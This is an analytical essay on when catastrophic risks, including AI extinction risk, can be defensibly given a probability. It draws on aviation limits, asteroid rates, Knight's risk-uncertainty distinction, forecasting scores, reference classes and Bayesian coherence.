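# When a catastrophic risk can be defensibly quantified

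## What it means to put a number on a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or losses in the many billions of dollars. Examples include reactor accidents, asteroid strikes, banking collapses and large terrorist attacks, and many researchers now add the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Regulators, insurers and scientists put numbers on such risks to compare them and decide how much to spend on prevention. The grounds for these numbers differ a great deal, even though the numbers look much alike.

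One of the best known comes from aviation. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration advises makers of large aircraft that any "catastrophic" failure condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. (Catastrophic has a lower bar here than elsewhere: it covers any failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.) British regulators arrived at the figure by simple division, during and after their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's own systems, which left one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred ways in which its systems could fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

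1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The figure is a limit set for each separate failure, not a rate measured over billions of hours of flight. The FAA says it is neither a goal nor an expectation for the accident rate.

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) estimates from telescope surveys and orbital mechanics that asteroids wider than 140 metres hit the Earth at a rate of about 9 in 100,000 a year. Unlike a figure chosen by a regulator, this rate is an estimate of how often something happens in nature.

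AI researchers sometimes state a chance that AI will kill everyone, often a round figure such as 10 per cent, and their figures vary widely. Each figure is a measure of how strongly one person expects the event after weighing the arguments, with no count of earlier cases or agreed calculation behind it. A doubter can ask the regulators for their division and the astronomers for their orbits, but it is much less clear what to ask of someone who says 10 per cent.

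### Knight's three kinds of probability

Economists have argued over which dangers can be quantified at least since Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) sorted probability judgements into three kinds. Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits, and his explanation depended on the difference between losses that a firm can predict in aggregate and losses that it cannot.

A priori probability comes from calculation. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect knows that the chance of a six is one in six, and would learn nothing more about that chance by throwing the die a few hundred thousand times. The throws differ only by chance. Knight thought that this kind of probability almost never occurs in business.

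Statistical probability comes from counting. An insurer cannot work out from first principles what share of a town's buildings will burn next year, so it tabulates past fires. Because buildings are less alike than throws of a die, insurers sort them into narrower groups and use judgement to adjust the rate for special circumstances. Even then the rate describes the group, and Knight doubted that anyone would confidently assert a "real" chance that a particular building will burn on a particular day.

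Estimates cover the remaining situations, where there is no valid basis for grouping cases. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer calculates where the factors allow it but ends with a judgement, and there are too few comparable decisions to show how often such judgements are wrong. Knight gave the general reason in the next chapter, where he wrote that "it is impossible to form a group of instances" when the situation is highly unique. He then fixed the vocabulary that economists still use, with "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for the rest. Uncertainty in this sense is now usually called Knightian uncertainty.

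Grouping cases matters because it turns a hazard into a predictable cost. Some bottles burst when champagne is made, but each producer loses a nearly constant share of them and can add the loss to the price, like the cost of labour. Insurance does the same for fires by pooling many owners. This reasoning works less well for catastrophes, even when the odds are known. Knight observed that sensible people hardly ever treat a single gamble as wholly isolated unless it stakes their whole fortune or life. Human extinction is the most extreme case of such a gamble, because there would be no later outcomes to average the loss over.

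Later users of Knight's distinction tend to drop two of his qualifications. One is that statistical probabilities and estimates differ only in degree. No case is absolutely unique, and Knight granted that anyone can form a class by accepting a loose enough notion of similarity. For instance, one could ask what share of all factory extensions succeed. A dispute about a number is therefore often a dispute about its reference class, the set of past cases from which someone takes a frequency for a new one. The base rate is how often the event occurs in that class.

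The other qualification is that people do attach probabilities to their estimates and act on them, and Knight did not think they could stop. He denied only that these probabilities have any objective standing. He saw a partial solution in grouping many judgements by the same person and observing how often that person is right. Modern tests of calibration, which compare stated probabilities with how often the events happen, rest on the same idea.

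*The Illusion of Control* (2025), published in the journal *Risks*, restates Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, drawing the line at whether a repeatable class of cases exists. Building on earlier research about overconfidence, it argues that deep expertise can lead people to put the line in the wrong place, because specialists come to treat uncertainty in their own field as measured risk. The argument is a reason to check experts' figures, but it does not measure how often experts err.

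### Randomness and ignorance

An outcome can be uncertain because the process that produces it is random, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty. It can also be uncertain because people don't know enough about the process, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

Knight gives the example of two men who must bet on drawing a red ball from an urn of red and black balls. One knows only that both colours are present, so he must act as though the chance were 50 per cent. The other knows that there are three red balls to every black one, so he puts the chance at 75 per cent. Counting the balls would change the first man's figure but not the second's, because the second man is uncertain only about which ball will be drawn.

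The boundary depends partly on how thoroughly a risk has been studied. Asteroids follow known mechanics, so once astronomers have tracked one well enough, they can usually replace a frequency with a nearly certain answer about whether it will hit Earth. Knight saw a difficulty in this, since complete knowledge would seem to leave only certainty and no probability. He favored the view that games of chance are truly indeterminate. In practice, analysts can leave that question open and ask how much of the uncertainty further research could remove.

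A single percentage doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from not knowing the true rate, and this can affect the results of calculations that use it. Suppose long testing has shown one engineer that a type of valve sticks once in 100 openings. A second engineer has no test results and thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 19 in 1,000. Those two rates average 1 in 100, so both engineers give the same figure for one valve. Suppose also that a system has two of these valves and fails only if both stick, and that each sticks independently of the other once the rate is fixed. The first engineer calculates a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. The second must average the squares of the two possible rates and gets about 1.8 in 10,000, nearly twice as much, because if the rate is high, it is high for both valves. The statement that AI has a 10 per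 cent chance of killing everyone is probably closer to the second engineer's figure, since few people who make it mean that some well-understood process ends in extinction one time in ten.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

A probability also has to be the probability of something. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two American engineers who worked on nuclear safety, built this into a definition in their 1981 paper *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*. In their account, describing a risk means answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario forms a triple with its likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triples.

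Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that ten people die and a yearly chance of 1 in a million that 10,000 people die both come to 0.01 expected deaths per year, yet a government might reasonably treat them very differently. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to rank the scenarios by severity and draw a curve that shows, for each level of harm, the chance of at least that much. On this view, the whole curve describes the risk, and a single number is either one point on it or a summary that leaves out some of its information.

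Official definitions of risk are looser. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two of them. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so risk can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The safety definition matches two of Kaplan and Garrick's three parts and leaves the third, the scenario, implicit.

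That omission can mislead readers. Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* puts the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, by an object about 10 kilometres across, at about one in a hundred million. That is some 9,000 times smaller than the rate Nugent and colleagues give for objects above 140 metres, yet either figure could fairly answer a question about "the chance of an asteroid strike" that doesn't specify a size. "The chance of an AI catastrophe" is at least as vague unless it is clear which events count and over what period.

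### Defensible numbers, and four kinds of claim

A number for a catastrophic risk is defensible when the people who offer it can state its basis, others can check and challenge that basis, and its likely error is small enough for the decision it will be used for. For example, an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten is too imprecise for pricing insurance, but it may be good enough for choosing between two dangers when one is a thousand times more likely than the other.

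In aviation, where the limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion, the FAA concedes that component failure rates are seldom precise and says that a calculated result within a factor of three of the limit could still pass. But a design that meets the limit on paper does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer believes it to be.

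People who disagree about the number for a catastrophic risk often have different kinds of claim in mind. A point estimate, such as 9 in 100,000 a year, is the hardest kind to support, because the evidence has to rule out values well above and well below it. Decisions that add or trade amounts require a point estimate, such as when an insurer sets a premium or a government weighs the cost of a flood barrier against the damage it would prevent.

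Giving a range requires less precision than giving a single number. Engineers might say that a dam has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. They must justify both ends and explain what the spread represents, such as disagreement between experts or statistical error. The range is precise enough if the owner would repair the dam at either end. If the owner would repair it only at the higher end, the engineers need to narrow the range, or the owner must decide without a more precise estimate.

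An upper bound requires evidence only that the risk is no higher than a given level. An analyst can establish one by making pessimistic assumptions throughout. A long run of trials without a failure also limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, even though the true rate remains unknown. Upper bounds are useful for granting permission, since a regulator can license a design once its maker has shown that the risk is below the tolerable level. Showing that something is dangerous requires a lower bound, because a high upper bound is compatible with no danger at all.

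A relative change says how much some factor raises or lowers a risk, for example that a tool doubles an attacker's chance of success. Where the factor is AI, researchers call the increase in an attacker's chance of success, reach or damage "uplift". Such a claim needs a fair comparison of cases with and without the factor, which a well-run trial can provide even when nobody knows the starting probability. The relative change is enough to choose between two safeguards for the same danger, but whether the danger deserves attention also depends on the starting probability. Doubling a probability of one in a million adds one chance in a million, while doubling a probability of one in twenty adds five percentage points.

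### Six candidate conditions

Writers on the subject appeal to at least six conditions that a risk must meet before someone can defend any of these claims about it.

- Repeatable events. Car crashes happen many times a day in broadly similar ways, so one crash tells us something about the next.
- A stable generating process. The generating process is whatever in the world produces the events that people count, and it is stable if it works tomorrow as it did in the period counted. Life insurers rely on next year's deaths coming about in much the same way as last year's.
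- Frequency data. Someone must have kept the count, and also the total to set it against, as when an airline logs engine shutdowns against hours flown.
- Steps that analysts can estimate separately. A hospital loses power only if the grid fails and the backup generator then does not start, and technicians can test the generator on any ordinary day.
- No opponent who adapts. A river does not search for the weakest point in a flood wall. A burglar does look for the unlocked window.
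- Observable precursors, meaning lesser events on the path to the catastrophe that happen more often than the catastrophe itself. Small leaks in a pipeline can warn of a rupture.

Each of these candidates needs testing against cases, and some may substitute for others. Nugent and colleagues did not need a historical record of large impacts because they could use orbital mechanics and a survey of asteroids. Aircraft engineers also have no long record of catastrophic failures in a new design, so they rely on the separate failure rates of its parts.

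The FAA does not use probabilities for every hazard. Its definition of external events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, and it does not consider crew errors feasible to quantify at present. It also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirement, reasoning that too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its likelihood. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The one-in-a-billion limit has lasted since the Concorde era partly because regulators applied it only to what they call "statistically controllable" hazards. A number for AI risk would also be easier to defend if it excluded hostile intent and human error, but it would then omit much of what people fear.

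### Four classes of AI risk

Those fears cover several kinds of risk. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, distinguishes misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as when an attacker gets its help in making a biological weapon. An accident is unintended harm from an AI failure. Structural risk comes from the way AI changes incentives and institutions. For example, two rival states might each hand military decisions to machines for fear that the other will act faster, even though neither state intends harm and no machine malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that considering only misuse and accidents overlooks such causes.

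Loss of control, meaning harm from AI that people can no longer direct or stop, would fall mostly under accidents in that scheme. It is worth separating when the subject is measurement, because everyday AI failures leave countable records, while a permanent loss of control has no past cases. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also lists loss of control separately from misuse in its scope. The classes can overlap, since a criminal might release a system and then lose control of it.

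The question has become pressing because lawmakers now expect answers. The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls on the developers who sign it to estimate and model the "systemic" risks of their most advanced systems. California's SB 53 also calls for developers to assess such risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, both leave the method largely undefined. The European code asks for "state of the art" methods without saying what these are, and there is no consensus on the matter. Jackson and colleagues argue that methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries transfer poorly because engineers there can specify and bound the ways a system may fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment. Ziosi and colleagues add that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate such systems and were written for narrower ones.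 Jackson and colleagues say this leaves regulators with qualitative descriptions and a variety of competing approaches.

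## The view that a number needs a record or a tested theory

One response to the lack of an agreed method is to reject the numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay on their website AI as Normal Technology. An existential risk is, roughly, a risk of human extinction or of a collapse on that scale. They argue that a probability has no authority by itself, which people forget because most published probabilities come from some established method. If they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for the evidence.

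### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can try to convince someone who doubts a number: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and personal judgement.

Induction works when the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. Coin tosses easily meet this condition. A car insurer's estimate for a driver might shift by a fifth depending on which past accidents it uses, which is close enough to set a premium. Choosing the past cases is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that someone estimating the chance of Greece leaving the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with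 mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

Deduction needs no past cases if both sides accept a model of how the world works. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching methodically for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. Estimates of asteroid risk come close to this, since physics links an asteroid's size to the damage it does. The nearest equivalents for AI use estimates of how much computing the human brain does to predict how much a human-level system will need. Their assumptions are much weaker, and the results have no bearing on loss of control.

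Proponents of this view argue that personal judgement, the remaining way to reach a number, still depends on induction or deduction and only spares the forecaster from explaining which. Estimates based on judgement also vary widely. In one 2022 tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the low estimates from skilled forecasters.

### The duty to give reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on these forecasts, but not to their use in academic work or a company's private planning. Their objection rests on the political premise that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of disputed beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, developers harmed by the ban can fairly ask why. Officials have no reason to give them if the ban is based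 on a forecaster's 10 per cent estimate that the forecaster cannot explain.

The premise also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor look hard for reasons why estimates might be too high and set aside reasons why they might be too low. Advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions, so Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those estimates. This seems fair to the people who would be restricted, but a state also owes reasons to the people who would suffer from an unregulated danger. They have not agreed to bear that danger either, and they could ask officials to justify doing nothing.

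### Why a track record may not help

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still point to past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that accuracy in forecasting elections, for example, carries over to something as different as extinction. They also argue mathematically that exaggerating small probabilities barely changes a forecaster's score under the usual methods.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −0.36 or −1.20 respectively, and closer to zero is better.

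Suppose two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. F is therefore the better forecaster. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score?

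If an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and F forecasts 0.001 while G forecasts 0.01, G's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, and G's expected logarithmic score is worse by about 0.007. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 per cent, so the average gap across all forecasts is much smaller, about 0.000025 on the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score. Luck has a far larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts will typically differ from its expected value by √(0.1/N). Reducing that error below the average gap takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

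They conclude that systematic exaggeration of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong. Much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different events. If both forecast the same events, the effects of luck would cancel wherever they agreed, and by the same arithmetic roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be needed to tell them apart under either score. Checking the low forecasts directly takes fewer still. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and that figure is right every time, there is only a 5 per cent chance that none of them happens. So one can detect that a forecaster exaggerates small risks, given a few hundred rare events whose outcomes are known within a reasonable time. No such set of events exists for extinction, and the doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over to it remains.

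The logarithmic score heavily penalises forecasters who give a very low probability to something that then happens, and the penalty is infinite if they gave it zero. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters do best to report the high end of their range. They add in a footnote that, more exactly, the score rewards reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 should report about 3.4 per cent, although the middle value is 0.1 per cent. This is not obviously a distortion, because the mean is the right figure for calculating expected losses, but it would mislead a reader who took it for the forecaster's typical guess.

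### What the existing numbers rest on

Many published figures for extinction or global collapse would fail this test. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

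Beard and colleagues grouped the methods, including some that nobody had yet used for this purpose, into ten types. They informally rated each type for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use by small research groups, and usefulness for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low | Extinction in general |
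| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how causes combine into a failure) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks (similar, but allowing causes to depend on each other) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium | None |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |
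| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low | Extinction in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, extinction in general |
| Weighting experts by skill | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, extinction in general |
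| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Extinction in general |

The philosophical arguments use neither a record nor a tested theory. The best known, the doomsday argument, starts from the idea that people alive today are unlikely to be among the very first humans who will ever live. Estimates from its different versions range from a less than 2.5 per cent chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years to a 20 per cent chance that it does so within a century.

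*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), an earlier working paper by two of the same researchers, lists the basis of the claims for each hazard. Estimates for the largest volcanic eruptions come from the dates of past ones. A figure of 4 per cent a year for influenza pandemics comes from a count of about ten in 250 years. One widely repeated figure, a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI causes extinction by 2100, comes from an informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The estimates for nanotechnology and synthetic biology come from expert opinion in a single 2015 report. Estimates for nuclear war combine counts from history with guesses by people who took part in the crises.

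This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the AI figures. But the ratings don't consistently favour records over judgement. Extrapolation from past data scored low for rigour, below structured questioning of experts. Only adapting large, established models scored high on every criterion except ease of use.

One dispute in the review suggests why. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that a laboratory working on dangerous influenza strains would start a pandemic. Four recorded infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years gave them a rate of 0.2 per cent a year, which they multiplied by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infection would spread widely. The result was between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory each year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist, started from their analysis but argued that the historical record ignored safety measures at the laboratories that actually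 do this research. He lowered the figure at each step to allow for those measures, in some cases by amounts he had to assume. According to Beard and colleagues, the two estimates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. Both sides had a record, but they disagreed about whether it described the laboratories in question.

### Who chooses the reference class

This is an instance of the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class someone picks. Estimates of the rate of nuclear crises have the same problem. Rowe and Beard describe how the engineer Martin Hellman counted three events in 50 years that might have set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a rate of 6 per cent a year. He left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, apparently because he did not want to seem alarmist. Including them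 would raise the rate to 10 per cent. A team led by Anthony Barrett treated the Cuban crisis alone as the most likely count, which gives 2 per cent.

Philosophers usually regard the reference class problem as an objection to defining probability as frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argued that other accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. If so, a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by calling the number a judgement.

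Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for many predictions made at once, but cannot solve it for one individual's probability. This puts an insurer with a million drivers in a better position than anyone estimating the chance of human extinction, whatever reference class they choose.

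Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They write that the lack of a reference class for AI extinction is "a matter of degree, not kind", and that analysts ultimately always rely on intuition to choose a class. They largely agree that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, and they allow that AI forecasts could improve. They would also trust forecasters with a good record on AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests, to predict further milestones.

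With those concessions, the standard has no fixed threshold. For Narayanan and Kapoor, how much similarity is enough depends on what a government wants to do with the number. An estimate too weak to justify a ban might still justify a research grant. That position is easier to defend than a flat rule against numbers without a record.

### Severity and the decision at hand

Beard and colleagues deliberately examined only how likely the hazards are and left out how severe they would be. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, took this up in a reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Baum split the probability in two:

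P(existential catastrophe) = P(initial event) × P(harm passes the threshold, given the event).

The threshold here is the collapse of civilisation. If nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year and a 10 per cent chance of causing collapse if it did, the yearly risk of collapse from nuclear war would be 0.1 per cent. History may provide some evidence about how wars begin, but the chance that one would cause collapse depends on how well survivors would cope, and modern civilisation has never collapsed. Even a good record of the initial event would therefore be only part of the evidence needed under this view.

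Baum also found that the easier methods tend to give poorer results. In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that trade-off but thought researchers could easily do better on both counts. In their original review, they had complained that many forecasters did not explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty, though doing either would have taken little effort.

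Baum also argued that decisions only sometimes need a probability. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) gives the example of switching off a light when leaving a room. This saves money and very slightly reduces global warming, so nobody has to calculate the risk of a climate catastrophe before doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), gives the example of restricting access to dangerous materials, which protects against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI.

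Other decisions involve a trade-off. Baum's examples include nuclear disarmament, which might make wars less destructive but more frequent, and restrictions on advanced AI, which might prevent a catastrophe but would also deprive society of the technology's benefits. Baum thinks such choices can require a quantitative analysis, and that near misses, knowledge of physical mechanisms and expert opinion can all inform it even if no such catastrophe has happened before.

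Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and say these would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The objection is a good one, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also has no record of past cases to support it.

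## The view that any uncertainty can be given a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor could not have predicted that restrictions would raise the risk without some sense of how likely various outcomes are. Subjective Bayesians think everyone is in this position. They hold that a probability is a degree of belief, so anyone with a belief about an event can give it a probability, even if nothing like it has happened before. (The name comes from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman whose theorem gives the rule for revising such beliefs in the light of new evidence.)

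### Belief as a willingness to bet

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, separately developed the idea that any uncertainty can be given a probability in work published in 1931. Both measured a belief by what a person would stake on it. Ramsey imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is right but could walk across a field to ask someone. If the wrong road would waste an hour and the traveller would spend at most six minutes on asking, the traveller acts as if there is a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, because six minutes is a tenth of an hour.

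Ramsey and de Finetti also argued that degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, because anyone who breaks the rules will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an engineer gives a 30 per cent chance that floods will overtop a levee this year, a 20 per cent chance that it will burst without being overtopped, and a 40 per cent chance that it will fail in one way or the other. The last figure should be 50 per cent, the sum of the first two. If she treats her probabilities as fair prices, she will pay £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if floods overtop the levee, and £20 for a ticket that pays £100 if it bursts without being overtopped. She will also sell, for £40, a ticket that pays £100 if either happens. She has spent £50 and taken in £40. If the levee fails, she collects £100 on one ticket and owes £100 on the one she sold, and if it holds, nobody owes anything,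 so she loses £10 either way.

Beliefs that cannot lead to a sure loss are called coherent. The engineer could become coherent by raising her last figure to 50 per cent, or by cutting the first two to 25 and 15. She could also say that the levee has a one in a million chance of failing, as long as her other figures were consistent with that. So she can use coherence to rule out some combinations of beliefs, but not to find which of the rest fits the levee. The argument also assumes that she has one price at which she would either buy or sell each ticket. Someone who would buy a ticket at £30 but sell it only at £50 can avoid a sure loss without having a single probability in mind.

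Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the view its most influential form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed seven postulates about consistent choice. Anyone whose choices satisfy them acts as if they had given every event a definite probability and then picked the option whose outcomes they value most on average. Savage offered the postulates as standards that a reasonable person would want to meet after thinking about them, not as a description of how people actually behave.

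### Knight's line as a matter of degree

If Savage was right, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty marks only a difference in the strength of the evidence. The online essay *Risk and uncertainty* defends this position by arguing that there is no sharp line between the two, because people never know a probability for certain and are never completely ignorant of one. Even the one-in-six chance of rolling a given number on a die is slightly doubtful, because the die may be worn or loaded. A new virus is a standard example of Knightian uncertainty, yet anyone would say that it is more likely to kill fewer than a million people than more than a trillion, because the world's population is far below a trillion.

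Knight granted that the difference was one of degree, but he denied that estimates about unique situations have any objective standing. Bayesians answer that a probability can guide a decision without having objective standing. Dominic Roser, a philosopher quoted in the essay, compares a policymaker who ignores poorly grounded probabilities to a pilot who shuts her eyes because her eyesight is weak. The comparison is persuasive as long as the pilot knows how weak her eyesight is. If she is confident that she sees a runway where there isn't one, she might do better to rely on someone else.

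Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, compares a fair coin, a coin that may be biased towards either side, and an unidentified process with outcomes arbitrarily divided into "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50 per cent in each case, although the person giving it knows much less about the last case than the first. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that listeners can ask how much evidence supports it. This is reasonable in conversation, but it helps less when millions of people read the figure in a headline. The evidence behind a figure can also change what follows from it, as it did for the two engineers with the sticking valves.

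Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 per cent. He thinks this sounds absurd only because people do know something, for example that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But the 50 per cent depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. If it is divided into three equally likely outcomes, destruction by accident, destruction by misuse and no destruction, the probability of destruction is two-thirds. Roser also objects to treating all outcomes as equally likely, because there is often no natural way to decide what counts as one outcome.

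### Unstated probabilities in decisions

The practical argument for this view is that people who refuse to state probabilities still act on them. Suppose a town could spend £2 million on a flood barrier that would prevent a loss of £100 million. If the council cares only about average cost, the barrier is worth building when the chance of the flood is above 2 per cent. A council that declines to build it is acting as though the chance is lower, even if it says that nobody can quantify the risk. However, its decision implies only an upper bound on the probability, not an exact figure.

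Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay against probabilities of AI catastrophe, observes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap steps that are easy to reverse, and wait for observable results before spending more. A Bayesian can accept this and still say that the size of the budget implies some judgment about the risk, which others could challenge more easily if the government stated it.

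Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, made a similar case in a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman argued that everyone makes claims about the future, and that verbal claims are harder to compare than numerical ones because people understand phrases such as "very unlikely" differently. Hickman also asked how much Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would raise the risk, and for what range of risk estimates their preferred policies would be suitable.

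Hickman also argued that numbers let people say in advance how evidence would change their minds. In one example, you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and Hickman puts it at 10 per cent. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. You had given such an attack a 1 per cent chance and now raise your estimate of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. Hickman had given it an 80 per cent chance and raises the estimate only to 10.2 per cent. The difference shows that you and Hickman disagreed about observable events as well as the distant outcome.

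Your figures in this example are incoherent. A 1 per cent chance of the attack, multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it, comes to 1 in 100,000, which is already ten times the overall chance you started with. This is probably a slip, since Hickman described your change as tenfold when it was a thousandfold. But it supports the case for numbers, because nobody could have found the mistake if you had said only that the risk was remote and that an attack would worry you. Hickman's own figures are consistent, provided that a period without an attack would lower the estimate to 9.2 per cent.

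Forecasts can also record how opinion shifts as news arrives. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. A single success cannot show that forecasters are accurate, and this question had a deadline and plenty of related history. Hickman thought the exact spread of estimates of extinction from AI mattered less than using forecasting to identify warning signs and scenarios to avoid.

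### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known challenge to Savage came from Daniel Ellsberg, an American analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which reasonable people knowingly depart from Savage's postulates. In the most famous, an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the player chooses between bets that pay as follows:

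| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose a bet on red over a bet on black, but choose black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Red has a one-third chance, so choosing it over black implies that black has a chance below one-third. Black-or-yellow has a two-thirds chance, so choosing it over red-or-yellow implies that yellow also has a chance below one-third. But the chances of black and yellow must add up to two-thirds, so they cannot both be below one-third.

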